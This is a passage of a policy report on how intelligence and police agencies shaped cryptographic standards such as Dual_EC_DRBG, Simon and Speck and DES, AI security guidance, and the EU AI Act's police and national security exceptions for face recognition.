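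Seven outside experts examined the affair for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes their individual assessments, which differ on how likely a back door was. Edward Felten of Princeton University thought it "highly likely", and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, thought it almost certain. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign, in what NIST told the reviewers, that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. The reviewers had not seen all the original correspondence, and the NSA sent nobody to their main meeting. Even so, a back door is still the best explanation for the choice of points, the refusal to replace them and the programme in Snowden's documents.

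Rivest believed that only the NSA could use the back door as long as it kept its number secret. Felten thought it also exposed users to criminals and foreign spies. Events at Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, support Felten. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Juniper had built the algorithm into its routers, apparently at the Defense Department's request. In 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the algorithm's parameters, which opened customers' encrypted traffic to someone other than the NSA. The hackers did not need the NSA's number because they could substitute their own point.

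### Why NIST deferred to the NSA

NIST had only four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC, and none of them was an expert on elliptic curves. They concentrated on the generators they had designed and left Dual_EC to the NSA. In one draft, Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" to look over a passage on Dual_EC's security because he had reached the limit of his competence.

The reviewers also blamed the way the committee worked. Its members knew and trusted each other, and gave less weight to criticism from outside. They discussed objections several times but kept poor records of how they had resolved them. NIST then adopted much of the X9 text without examining it afresh. One NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked itself whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

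The law also contributed by requiring NIST to consult the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, a joint working group with three members from each agency reviewed new security techniques before publication. If the members could not agree, either agency could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until it was settled. The NSA had got its way in this group on both the Clipper chip and a standard for digital signatures. The 2010 version of the agreement dropped the appeal procedure, and neither the reviewers nor the documents establish that anyone at the NSA used it, or threatened to, over Dual_EC. Misplaced trust and a shortage of experts are enough to explain what NIST did. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, judged NIST negligent but lacked the evidence to say whether it was complicit.

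NIST began to change its procedures while the review was under way. By October 2014 it had started to re-examine its other cryptographic publications, according to NIST (2014). In 2016 it adopted rules under which it accepts contributions to a draft standard only in writing and names the NSA wherever the agency has helped with a design. The rules also describe open competitions, in which researchers from many countries submit designs and try to break each other's, as an "especially powerful vehicle" for developing some standards. NIST had held such a competition to replace DES. By 2019 it had more than tripled its number of cryptographers.

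These are real improvements, but they fall short of what some reviewers wanted. Rivest had suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers and public disclosure of all communications with the NSA on standards. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and secrecy rules can prevent it from naming individual NSA employees. The open competitions probably protect users best, because users do not have to trust anyone's account of how a cipher was designed.

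### Simon and Speck

NIST recovered its standing surprisingly fast. Kostyuk and Landau attribute this partly to the reforms and partly to the lack of another body that could do its work. The NSA found it harder to recover, as it learned when it tried to have two more ciphers standardised.

In June 2013, less than three months before the Dual_EC reports, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power, such as sensors and electronic tags. The United States proposed them to ISO. According to Reuters' *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (2017), experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and elsewhere suspected that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Several cited Dual_EC. The agency withdrew the weaker versions, but the ISO committee abandoned the rest of the proposal in April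 2018.

Nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions of either cipher, so ISO may have turned down a sound design. But the opponents also had technical reasons. *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck Block Cipher Families* (Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, 2021) describes how delegates repeatedly asked the NSA to explain its design choices and found the answers inadequate. Ashur was one of the opponents, which may bias the account. Still, the NSA did not publish detailed design notes until 2017, four years after it published the ciphers, and many experts were no longer willing to take its word in the meantime after Dual_EC.

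The rejection was also incomplete, because a different ISO committee, responsible for electronic tags, published standards for both ciphers later in 2018. Google added Speck to the Linux operating system that year for cheap Android phones, but switched to another method within months after objections. The agency's loss of trust kept its ciphers out of the general standard, but the electronic tag committee, which had narrower needs, was less concerned.

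### DES as a counterexample

NSA contributions can also strengthen a standard. In the 1970s the agency helped to evaluate IBM's design for DES, the first public federal cipher. The final version contained unexplained changes to its S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data, and critics suspected a back door for years. Around 1990, academic researchers published a technique called differential cryptanalysis, which traces how small changes in a message affect its encrypted form, and the new S-boxes proved to resist it well. Lipner notes that IBM's earlier design, despite its 128-bit key, had offered less than 56 bits of protection against an attacker who knew the technique.

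IBM's designers later said they too had known of the technique and had kept quiet at the NSA's request, so the agency deserves only part of the credit. The NSA also pressed for the shorter key. In 1998 a $250,000 machine found a DES key in 56 hours. A strong cipher with a short key may have suited an agency with large computers, because an enemy would find no shortcut but the key could still be found by trying every possibility. Felten saw the shorter key as a possible early sign of the NSA's mixed motives.

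For about fifteen years, nobody outside a small group could tell that the changes to the S-boxes had fixed a weakness. The NSA's secrecy made its help look much like sabotage, so the agency lost some of the trust it had earned.

### Intelligence agencies and AI security guidance

Agencies with the same double role now help write advice on protecting AI systems from attack. The most influential is Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. In November 2023 it published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with CISA, the American agency for civilian networks. Agencies from 18 countries, including the NSA and the FBI, endorsed the guidelines, which list companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors. The guidelines advise developers to consider likely attacks at the design stage, check where their software and data come from, protect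 their models from theft and watch for suspicious behaviour after release.

This advice reached a formal European standard in a little over two years:

| Date | Document | Publisher | Documented agency role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | NCSC and CISA | The NCSC led the drafting; the NSA and FBI co-signed |
| January 2025 | *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* | UK science and technology department | The department worked with the NCSC and built on its guidelines |
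| April 2025 | Technical specification TS 104 223 | ETSI | The department submitted the code; the NCSC says it worked with ETSI |
| January 2026 | European Standard EN 304 223 | ETSI | The standard grew out of the specification |

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has companies, public bodies and universities among its members. Its specification keeps the British code's 13 principles, which range from staff training and design to the safe disposal of old models and data. National standards bodies approved the 2026 version. The standard is voluntary, though governments and large companies can require their suppliers to follow it.

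This is a clearer case of influence than most, because anyone can compare the texts and see the agency's advice repeated from one to the next. But it is weak evidence that the NCSC overcame opposition, because AI companies contributed from the start and also want to protect their models from theft.

The standard also offers much less room for a hidden back door than Dual_EC did. It contains no secret constants, and ETSI lets anyone download it free, whereas X9 charged for its drafts. An agency that wanted to weaken it would have to leave out a protection or add a harmful requirement, and outside experts could notice either. The standard does require operators to log what the system and its users do, so that they can investigate attacks, and those logs could also be useful to police with a court order or to an intruder. Nothing published suggests that the agencies proposed logging for surveillance,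 and security engineers would want it anyway, but how long companies keep the logs matters to users.

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023. In April 2024 the centre issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May 2025 it followed with *AI Data Security*, which recommends that companies track the origin of their training data and use digital signatures to detect tampering. In December 2025 it joined Australian, European and other American agencies in issuing advice on using AI in industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations and waterworks. Companies are not required to follow any of this guidance. Each document's cover lists the agencies that endorsed it, but does not show who wrote which part or whether anyone objected.

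Openness matters more here than which agency writes the standard. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC because NIST had published the algorithm, including the suspicious points. Outside experts can examine the AI guidance in the same way, but they can't examine the NSA's classified benchmark for frontier models.

### The standards for the EU AI Act

ETSI's standard is separate from the standards the European Commission ordered for the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which bring together Europe's national standards organisations, to write standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. Once the Commission accepts such a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

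Police forces have an interest in these standards, which affect how accurate a police face recognition system must be, how the supplier measures accuracy and whether anyone independent checks the measurement. Under Article 43 of the Act, a company that sells a high-risk face recognition system may assess the product itself if it has fully applied the accepted standards. Otherwise an outside body must examine it, normally the data protection authority if the system is meant for the police.

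Defence ministries have less at stake, because the Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency has been working on the subject separately and published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025. Companies that sell the same product to armies and civilian customers must still follow the Act for the civilian version, so civilian standards may indirectly influence military products.

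There is little public evidence of who represents the police in this work. Experts join the drafting committee through national standards organisations, many of which do not publish their delegates' names. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the 143 committee members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. The clearest sign of police interest is still the Innovation Hub's working group on biometric systems, which shows that police bodies want a say in how the technology is measured, but not that they wrote or changed any of the AI Act's standards.

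## Police exceptions in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Technical standards will affect how accurate police face recognition in the EU must be. Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices, determines whether police may use it live in public places. Governments, police and members of the European Parliament argued over this article for more than two years and settled it only in the last hours of the negotiations, in December 2023.

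The Act uses the term "remote biometric identification" for identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Article 5 restricts "real-time" use, in which the system identifies people while they are in front of the camera or shortly afterwards. Police who search recordings later come under looser rules.

### Four versions of the rule

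In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious offences. The Commission took these offences from the European arrest warrant's list of 32, which includes terrorism and swindling.

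Member state governments widened these exceptions in the position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022. A threat no longer had to be imminent, and each country could add its own offences. CDT Europe, the Brussels office of an American digital rights group, said the Council's text significantly narrowed the scope of the Commission's proposal, particularly through exemptions.

Parliament instead voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live identification that also covered private companies (Biometric Update, *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*). Centre-right members had tried to restore some exceptions for police but lost the vote.

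| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Police ban with exceptions | Police ban with exceptions | Ban for everybody, no exceptions | Police ban with exceptions |
| Searches for people in danger | Potential victims of crime, including missing children | Potential victims of crime | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing persons |
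| Threats | Imminent threat to life or safety; terrorist attack | Substantial threat to life, health, safety or critical infrastructure; terrorist attack | None | Imminent threat to life or safety; genuine threat of a terrorist attack |
| Suspects | 32 offences, if the maximum sentence is at least 3 years | The same, plus any other offence with a maximum of at least 5 years | None | 16 offences, if the maximum is at least 4 years |
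| Urgent use without permission | Police may ask during or after use | Police must ask during use | None | Police must ask within 24 hours |

Parliament did not get the ban it voted for, but police also got narrower powers than the Commission first proposed. The list of offences is half as long, and urgent cases now have a deadline. The first draft already contained exceptions for police, so the fact that the final Act has them does not prove that lobbying in the Council put them there. The governments did, however, keep the exceptions after Parliament had voted to remove them.

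### What the governments wanted

The governments' demands are unusually well documented. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) analyses more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, who prepare the Council's decisions. France was the most active government and also campaigned for a broad national security exclusion.

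In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of offences for which police could use live face recognition. Greece demanded that any ban leave out prisons and border areas. On 15 November, France had also warned that companies might move to places where fundamental rights "did not play a role".

The case for live identification is strongest when police know whom they are looking for and have little time, as with an abducted child or a man on his way to plant a bomb. The British arrest figures suggest the technology can find wanted people, although Britain is outside the EU and uses it more freely. Opponents called for a complete ban in ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a statement the anti-racism network published a week before the last talks. They objected mainly to the effect on everyone else who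 passes the camera. The Commission has acknowledged that identifying people in public without their knowledge can discourage them from speaking and assembling freely. The exceptions are meant for rare emergencies, but a police force that wants to be ready for one must install the cameras and software beforehand, and may then look for other uses.

The governments and Parliament also disagreed about three other police tools and about the EU's register of high-risk AI systems (those the Act permits under strict conditions).

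| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | High-risk when police or border guards use it | High-risk when police or border guards use it | Banned for police and border guards, at work and in education | Banned only at work and in education |
| Predicting who will offend | High-risk | High-risk | Banned if based on profiling, personality or past behaviour | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality |
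| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned, with an unclear exception for police |
| Register | Public, including police systems | Leaves out police and border systems | Public, including use by authorities | Police and border systems in a closed section |

Emotion recognition software is designed to infer what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily signs. Henning notes in *The Member States' Wish List* that many researchers doubt it works. At a meeting on 29 November 2023, Denmark's ambassador argued that any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, objects that legislators banned the software in offices and schools because of the imbalance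 of power there, and that the imbalance is greater when the police are involved. This objection is hard to answer, because a suspect is less able to refuse than an employee.

Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing in October 2023 as "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Spain already used such software, so its police had a stake in the negotiations it was chairing as holder of the Council's rotating presidency. A month later, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland spoke against a complete ban. Under the final text, police may not use profiles alone to score a district's residents on how likely they are to commit burglary. They may use software to help assess a man whose fingerprints they found on a broken window, because they already have a fact linking him to the crime. They may also send patrols to streets that a program marks as risky. Fair Trials, a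 criminal justice group, criticises this last gap in the ban because police forces across Europe widely use geographic prediction, which the group says reinforces discrimination.

The French government explained its position on biometric categorisation, the sorting of people by bodily features, in a paper of 24 November 2023. It wanted police to be able to search for people who display a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge, if they are involved in violent extremism or pose a terrorist risk. Detectives with footage of an attack may have few other leads. But the search would also pick out peaceful people who wear the same badge.

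The final Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired images, in a sentence that also mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Statewatch found that the English wording allows two readings and that the Spanish version supports the one more generous to police. The Data Protection Supervisor has warned against treating the sentence as a general exemption. The courts have not yet chosen between the readings, so Maggiore and colleagues go too far when they write that police will be free to use these systems.

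Only the Commission, the Data Protection Supervisor and national regulators can see the register's entries on police and border systems. These entries also omit what data a system uses and how it works. Police reasonably worry that criminals could use a detailed register to avoid detection. Statewatch accepts secrecy about particular investigations but argues that the public should know what methods police have. A public entry that named the type of tool, without saying where police use it, would have met most of this concern. As it is, a defence lawyer can't use the register to find out whether a force has software that may have singled out a client.

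### The police lobby

Police chiefs also lobbied in public through the European Police Chiefs Convention, which published a statement in May 2022 asking for specific exemptions from the Act. The European Clearing Board's AI group, which France and the Netherlands jointly led in 2023, worked out of public view. Europol was directly involved because its Innovation Lab must join every such group and provide its secretariat.

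The group's March 2023 agenda lists amendments that worried the group, including proposed bans on live identification, biometric categorisation, individual crime prediction and face databases scraped from the internet. In June the group discussed what Parliament's text meant for its position paper. After the deal it turned to implementation, and by September 2024 it was following the Commission's work on guidelines for the Act.

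The group's claim to have changed the Council's position is most believable on the rule about registering police systems. The Commission's draft would have listed these systems in a public database. The Council exempted them in December 2022, after the group had spent months preparing papers for the Council's working party, and few people outside the security agencies had much reason to care about this clause. The Council did not get everything it wanted, since police must now register their systems, but in a section of the database that is closed to the public.

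The claim is weaker for live face recognition, because many governments wanted exceptions anyway. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, and in June it presented a compromise text that dealt first with biometric recognition, according to Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition*. French policy alone could therefore explain the change in the Council's text.

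The demands about police that Statewatch and Maggiore and colleagues quote are all for exceptions, and none is for money or staff to comply with the Act. This fits the prediction that agencies prefer an exemption to funding for compliance, though ambassadors meeting about an AI law would not usually ask for a larger police budget anyway.

### The trilogue of December 2023

By October 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had named the Council's police exemptions as one of three main obstacles to a deal, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*. The last trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators talked through the night and well into the next day, adjourned, then met again on 8 December and finished late that day. Henning puts the total at more than 30 hours and Common Dreams (2023) at 37.

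The negotiators dealt first with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy had called for lighter rules on these models, and some observers had feared that the talks would collapse over the issue, but the negotiators reached agreement on it in the first sitting. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted by the time they turned to the prohibitions, at six in the morning.

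The Council then presented a text headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which Henning published in full. It offered Parliament bans on emotion recognition at work and in education and on building face databases from images scraped off the internet. In return, police would keep live identification, under conditions. Tudorache supported the Council's demands for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator and also a Social Democrat, opposed the demands, and Parliament's team eventually answered with a list of further bans.

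A comparison of the Council's text with the final Act shows what Parliament gained in the last round:

- The list of offences shrank from 19 to 16, losing computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.
- The deadline for requesting permission after an urgent start fell from 48 hours to 24.
- Police lost the right to start an urgent operation before completing an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights.
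- The Council would have banned police only from opening an investigation solely because of a computer's prediction. The final Act bans the prediction itself if it rests solely on profiling or personality.
- The Council would have let police sort people by religion or politics if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime. The final Act has no such clause, although its exception for law enforcement may have a similar effect.

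Governments gained something too. In the Council's draft, only a court could authorise live identification, but the final Act also allows an independent administrative authority to do so if its decisions are binding. They also avoided Parliament's bans on live identification and on emotion recognition by police.

Trilogues leave no public minutes, so outsiders cannot establish whether Parliament gave ground on policing in exchange for rules on foundation models. The order in which the topics were negotiated is evidence against a simple swap. But no part of a trilogue deal is final until the whole deal is agreed, and by the Friday both sides had much to lose if the talks failed. The Spanish presidency also wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024.

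Some exceptions caused far less argument. The Council's text uses the term "sensitive operational data" seven times, mostly to let police withhold information from regulators, companies or the public. Several of these clauses are already marked "draft agreement". The term was not in the Commission's proposal, and Statewatch complains that nobody knows exactly what it covers. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but another agreed clause lets member states that consider this requirement disproportionate exempt police and border guards by law.

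Police may also help test high-risk systems on members of the public without their consent, if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must not harm the people involved, and the testers must delete those people's personal data afterwards.

### How police get permission

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the wording now in force. A police force that wants to identify people live in a public place has to meet these conditions:

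1. The country must have a law that allows it. National law can permit fewer purposes or offences than the Act, and without such a law police may not use live identification at all.
2. The operation must be strictly necessary for one of the purposes in the final column of the first table above.
3. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for.
4. The force must assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and how staff will supervise the system.
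5. It must register the system in the closed section of the EU database. In an urgent case it may register after starting.
6. A court or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. It has to be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate and is limited in time, place and the people sought.
7. In an urgent case police may start without permission but must request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the request fails, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.
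8. The force must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act, of each use. Nobody may take a decision that harms a person legally on the basis of the system's output alone.

Suppose a city police force is looking for a man suspected of armed robbery, and an informant expects him to catch a train from the central station on Saturday. Armed robbery is on the Act's list and carries a maximum sentence above four years. If national law also covers the offence, the force can ask a judge to approve cameras at the station entrances from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. that day, with only this man's photograph on the watchlist. The judge should refuse a request to load the photographs of everyone wanted in the city, because most of them are unrelated to the operation.

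If the informant calls only at 7 a.m. on Saturday and the train leaves at 7:40, the force can switch the system on at 7:15. It must apply to the judge as soon as it can, and no later than 7:15 on Sunday. The force must complete the rights assessment before using the system, so to act this quickly it has to have prepared one in advance. If the judge refuses, police must delete everything the system produced, but Article 5 does not specify what happens to a man they have already arrested.

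An alert only gives officers someone to check. If 50,000 people pass through the station and the system wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will flag about five innocent passengers and at most one robber.

The force could not do any of this to catch a shoplifter, according to the Commission's guidelines, as reported in Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The guidelines also rule out broad, untargeted searches, but they are not binding. The meaning of "each use" is unclear. A judge could treat a single Saturday as one use or approve a campaign of several weeks, and the Act sets no maximum length.

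In Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, calls the result an "in-principle prohibition" with complex conditions and exceptions. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, thinks the exceptions will change little, because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel answers that oversight mostly starts after a violation, and that the people most affected are often unable to complain. The Act partly meets her objection for live identification, since a judge normally decides beforehand whether to allow it.

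Her objection is stronger for recorded footage. If the same police force waits until Sunday to search the station's recordings, it may look for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence. It must request authorisation within 48 hours, but needs none to first identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Parliament had wanted a judge to approve every such search in advance. Early reports of the December deal included the word "serious" before "crimes", but the word was not in the legal text once officials had finished drafting it.

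### The bans in force and Hungary's Pride law

The Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The bans on police biometrics rest partly on the EU treaties' article on data protection, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Ireland and Denmark have special arrangements for police cooperation under the treaties, so several of the police bans do not bind them. By early 2025, Sweden and the Czech Republic were preparing laws on live face recognition, and the Czech proposal for airports was meant to avoid even the Act's limits.

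Hungary tested the rules within weeks, when its parliament passed a law on 18 March 2025 that let police ban events such as the Budapest Pride march on the stated ground of protecting children. People who took part in a banned event faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use face recognition to identify them. The law also extended police face recognition powers to all petty offences.

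Taking part in a banned march is not among the 16 offences listed in the Act, so police could not lawfully identify the marchers live. But the Hungarian system takes still pictures submitted by police and compares them with official photographs, so the government could argue that this was not live identification. Civil liberties groups replied that police could get results while the march was still going on. The Act's definition supports them, because it counts identification after "limited short delays" as live in order to prevent evasion.

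If police searched the pictures days later, the search would fall under the rules on recordings, which had not yet taken effect. EU data protection law already applied and allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, which is hard to show for an offence punished with a €500 fine. But a marcher would have had to make that argument in court after being identified.

Police banned the march, but Budapest's mayor held it as a city event on 28 June 2025. More than 100,000 people came, and in July police announced that they would not fine participants. The threat of identification did not prevent a large turnout, but it is not known how many people stayed at home because of it. Hungarian authorities were mainly responsible for enforcing the Act. The Commission could take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, but such cases usually take years.

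### Border databases and the Digital Omnibus

The large EU databases for policing and migration have the longest delay. They include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and ETIAS, a new system that will use an algorithm to screen visa-free travellers for security, migration and health risks. Under Article 111 of the *EU AI Act*, AI components of these databases that go into service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act. The Article 5 bans still apply to them in the meantime, so Statewatch's description of the delay as a total exemption is too strong. But ETIAS may screen millions of travellers before the rules on data quality, accuracy and human oversight apply to it.

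The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, also gave police forces more time to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left the rules on live identification unchanged but postponed the start of most duties for high-risk police systems, including those on searching recordings, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, and these now include any system in service before December 2027. Police forces therefore gained 16 months in which to introduce systems that do not have to comply until August 2030, provided they do not significantly change the systems' design.

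The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Companies that sell recruitment or credit software got the same extra time, so the delay is poor evidence of police influence.

Article 5 requires a rights assessment "as provided for in Article 27" before any live identification, but Article 27 does not apply until December 2027. The better reading is that police already need one, because Article 5 has been in force since 2025 and makes the assessment a condition of authorisation. Police could still argue that they need none until Article 27 applies.

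The Omnibus also changes how police use of AI is checked. National equality bodies and similar watchdogs could previously use the Act to request documents directly from those who held them. They must now go through the market surveillance authority, which for police systems is normally the data protection authority, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. This makes them depend on regulators that Statewatch describes as short of money and staff. Police may also reuse parts of their existing data protection assessments in the new rights assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment written about privacy may barely cover discrimination or freedom of assembly.

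The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. The ban on child sexual abuse material has a law enforcement exception, which allows police to generate such material to investigate crime where national law permits it.

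## The national security exclusion in European AI law

Under the AI Act, police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority before they use cameras to identify people on the street in real time. An intelligence service that uses the same cameras only for national security does not need this permission, because Article 2(3) excludes its work from the Act. The service also does not have to assess the effect on people's rights or enter the system in the EU register, and the bans in Article 5 do not apply to it. The same exclusion covers defence ministries.

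### What Article 2(3) excludes

Under the first part of the article, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect the member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. The second part excludes AI systems in so far as they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third part also excludes systems that have not been put on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU solely for those purposes. For example, a Belgian intelligence officer could read reports produced by a system in Virginia without making its American operator subject to the Act.

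The exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, regardless of who does it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, give the example of a private company that an intelligence agency hires to gather intelligence with live face recognition. The Act does not apply to the company while it does this, but would apply if it did the same for a police investigation. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also investigates crimes as a police force, so the Act could apply to one of its cases and not to the next. The Act always applies to Europol and Frontex, presumably because they are EU agencies and the exclusion protects the powers of member states.

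The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. Recital 24 deals with systems that have more than one use or change from one use to another. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and help courts interpret them.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for defence | No |
| A company sells one system to both police and intelligence services | Yes, and the company must make it comply, but the intelligence services' own use stays outside |
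| An army lends a defence system to police or aid workers, even temporarily | Yes, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must ensure that it complies |
| An army starts using a system sold for civilian purposes | Not to the army's use |

The third row could matter in an emergency. If soldiers want to use targeting software for even a week to identify flood survivors, someone must first check whether the Act imposes duties on that use.

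The last row is open to more than one reading. According to the recital's final sentence, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, a civilian system used for defence "should not fall within the scope" of the Act. The better reading is that this excludes only the military use, because Article 2(3) excludes a system only "in so far" as it serves an excluded purpose. Under a literal reading, a single military customer could exempt a product from the Act for everybody.

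### From a military clause to a national security clause

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems for military purposes. Eighteen governments then sent written comments, and in November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, added national security to the exclusion. In a progress report, the Council described this as the main change to the law's scope and cited the EU treaties to justify it. Slovenia's text, quoted in EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, referred to systems "exclusively developed or used for national security purposes".

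The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether the law would cover a system that a company developed without a government order, to sell only to armed forces. The final Act excludes such a system, because the exclusion depends on the purpose for which the company markets it, regardless of who developed it.

Minutes of the member state ambassadors' meetings, which Maggiore and colleagues obtained for the journalists' cooperative Investigate Europe, show the French government's role in this. On 18 November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The ambassadors settled the Council's position that day, and ministers formally adopted it in December. Eight other governments backed France at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy,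 Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

Parliament's position of June 2023 had kept the Commission's narrower military clause. Someone who took part in the negotiations for Parliament told the journalists that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it". By their account, Parliament conceded that a state invoking national security needs neither approval from a national authority nor an entry in a public register for surveillance in public places. A lawyer working for the centre-right group in Parliament said that Article 2(3) "goes against every Constitution" and worried that France could ask the Chinese government to take satellite pictures and then buy the data.

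Parliament got part of what it wanted when the final Act restored the word "exclusively", which was in the Commission's military clause but which the Council had left out of its position. Without that word, a company that sold the same system to police and intelligence agencies could have argued more easily that the Act did not apply to it.

The minutes are good evidence of what France wanted, but weaker evidence that it caused the result. The exclusion that France wanted to "maintain" was already in the draft because Slovenia had added it a year earlier. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exemptions to "a number of Member States" without singling out France. Maggiore and colleagues name no government that opposed the exclusion, so it might well have survived without French pressure. They quote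 only a fragment of the French statement, their sources in Parliament are anonymous and were on the losing side, and the French government did not answer their questions. The extracts also do not show whether the demand came from the intelligence services, the interior ministry or the president's office.

The journalists also overstate the result when they write that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on political protests. The Commission's guidelines keep ordinary policing, including preventing threats to public security, within the Act. To be exempt, a police force would have to show that it was really protecting national security, which the EU's Court of Justice has defined fairly narrowly.

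France and its allies made similar demands in other negotiations. Fanta and Lavrilleux reported that France, Italy and Greece were among seven governments seeking broader wording in the EU's media freedom law, which was meant to protect journalists from state spying. This suggests that the governments were defending a general principle about national security rather than thinking of a particular AI system.

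### The treaty and the EU Court's rulings

The principle comes from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which states that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments take this to mean that EU law does not apply to national security. The Court of Justice rejected this broad reading in two judgments on 6 October 2020.

*Privacy International* concerned British intelligence agencies that obtained telephone and internet records in bulk from communications companies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep such records about all their customers. Governments argued that these measures served national security and therefore fell outside EU law. The Court held that EU law does not cease to apply merely because a state takes a measure to protect national security.

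According to Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the Court held that EU law on communications privacy does not apply when an intelligence service intercepts messages with its own equipment. It does apply when the state orders a telephone company to keep or hand over records, because the law regulates the company. Judges can then ask whether the order is necessary and proportionate.

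The Court also defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. In later cases it held that road safety and the administration of the courts do not qualify. A threat to national security must be genuine, either present or foreseeable, and more serious and specific than the permanent risk of crime or unrest. Under this test the Hungarian government could hardly use national security to justify identifying people who joined a banned Pride march. It had not tried to when Prabu and Wisniak wrote about the case, although they think it easily could.

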